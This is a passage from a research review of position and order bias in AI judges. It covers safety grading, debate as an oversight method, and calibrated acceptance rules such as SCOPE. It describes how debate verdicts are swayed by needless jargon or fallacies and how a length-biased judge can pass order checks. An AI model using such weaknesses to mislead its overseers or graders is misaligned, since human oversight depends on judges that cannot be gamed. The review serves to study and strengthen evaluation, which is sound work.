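Few studies have measured order effects in safety grading, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant believed theirs was the first. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about topics such as self-harm and misinformation, and measured how much a model's win rate changed when its answers moved to the other position. This change is roughly D. It ranged from zero for Command R to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured the second answer. Seven of the 11 judges favoured the second answer and three favoured the first. Repeating the same prompts changed win rates by no more than 0.6 points, so chance can't explain the larger changes.

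SAGE also includes safety questions. The 13 judges were inconsistent on 10% to 34% of the easy safety pairs and 23% to 58% of the hard ones, about as often as on other subjects.

There is even less evidence on debate, a proposed method of oversight in which two AI models argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In the 72 judgments of unmanipulated debates, people identified the culprit 75% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 32% when that side spoke second. The first speaker therefore won about 70% of the time, whether or not it was accusing the culprit.

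This apparent order effect is very large, but it comes from only four stories, each with one speaking order. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke second may have been more misleading, especially since the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers suspected most. Running every story in both orders would show whether speaking order caused the difference. The study's main result is more secure. Rewriting one side's speeches with tricks such as needless jargon or logical fallacies moved verdicts 8.6 points toward that side, whether or not it was telling the truth. Balancing the speaking order would not remove this effect.

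A swap test is also harder to run on a debate than on two separate answers. The second speaker can reply to the first, so reversing the order properly means holding the debate again, and the new arguments may be better or worse.

The closest test with AI judges comes from law. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave AI judges arguments from two parties to a dispute. Eight judge models had a significant lean toward one position, and reversing the parties' order changed a substantial share of individual outcomes. The baseline for comparison was how consistent the models were when they read no arguments. Verdicts may vary more from run to run when there are arguments to weigh, so repeated runs with the arguments included would have been a better baseline.

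Two other studies measure something slightly different. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models ranked the arguments in a debate, and their performance depended on where an argument appeared, though later arguments also differ from earlier ones in ways other than position. In *When Order Matters* (2026), a strong model discussed questions with two weaker ones, without a separate judge. The strong model's influence on the group's final answer was 21 points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last.

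### Using flips as a warning

A flip suggests that a verdict is doubtful, so a developer can ask people to judge the pair, as Wang and colleagues did in 2023 for the 20% of pairs with the most mixed verdicts. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested how well flips identify wrong verdicts, using four open judges and three benchmarks. When a correct verdict was compared with a wrong one, agreement between the two orders ranked the correct one as more trustworthy 66% to 77% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

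The judge's own probability from a single call did slightly better than the plain flip in 11 of 12 comparisons and equally well in the other. Averaging the probabilities from both orders did better still, at 69% to 82%. The plain flip is therefore most useful for closed models whose probabilities aren't available.

SCOPE turns the averaged probability into a rule for when to accept a verdict. It uses pairs that people have already labelled to find the loosest threshold that keeps errors within a chosen limit. For a limit of 10%, a threshold that accepts 100 of the labelled pairs may let through at most 9 errors, which leaves a small margin for the next case. With this rule, SCOPE could accept only 25% to 54% of the judges' verdicts on MT-Bench and 59% to 98% on RewardBench. People would have to decide the rest.

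SCOPE needs human labels to catch errors that don't depend on order. A judge that always picked the longer answer with complete confidence would look certain in both orders, but the labelled pairs would show that half its verdicts were wrong, and SCOPE would accept none of them. The 10% limit applies only on average, and only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. Cai and colleagues also treat removing the order effect and matching human preferences as separate steps, and use a limited number of human comparisons for the matching.

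Ba and colleagues try to find doubtful verdicts without labels. Their risk score combines the panel's uncertainty, mismatches between each judge and the others, and sensitivity to changes such as an order swap. In the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, the majority verdict was still wrong on 6% to 24% of items, depending on the benchmark. This is a clear improvement on 19% to 37%, but still far too many errors for a system that acts on each verdict without review.

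A varied panel can reduce position bias because its judges lean in different directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three that included Llama 3 70B, which leaned 18 points toward the first answer, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which leaned 16 points toward the second. The panel was still sensitive to order, but much less so than most single judges. A bias toward apologies was harder to balance out, because nine of the 11 judges favoured them. Several copies of one model may be worse than a single judge. When Feng and colleagues had copies of a Qwen model debate before judging, the inconsistency rate rose in three of four tests.

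Items with known answers can reveal biases shared by a panel of judges. A developer can create such an item by adding an apology, a fake citation or some padding to an existing answer, then asking the judge to compare the altered version with the original. The correct verdict is a tie, so nobody has to label the pair.
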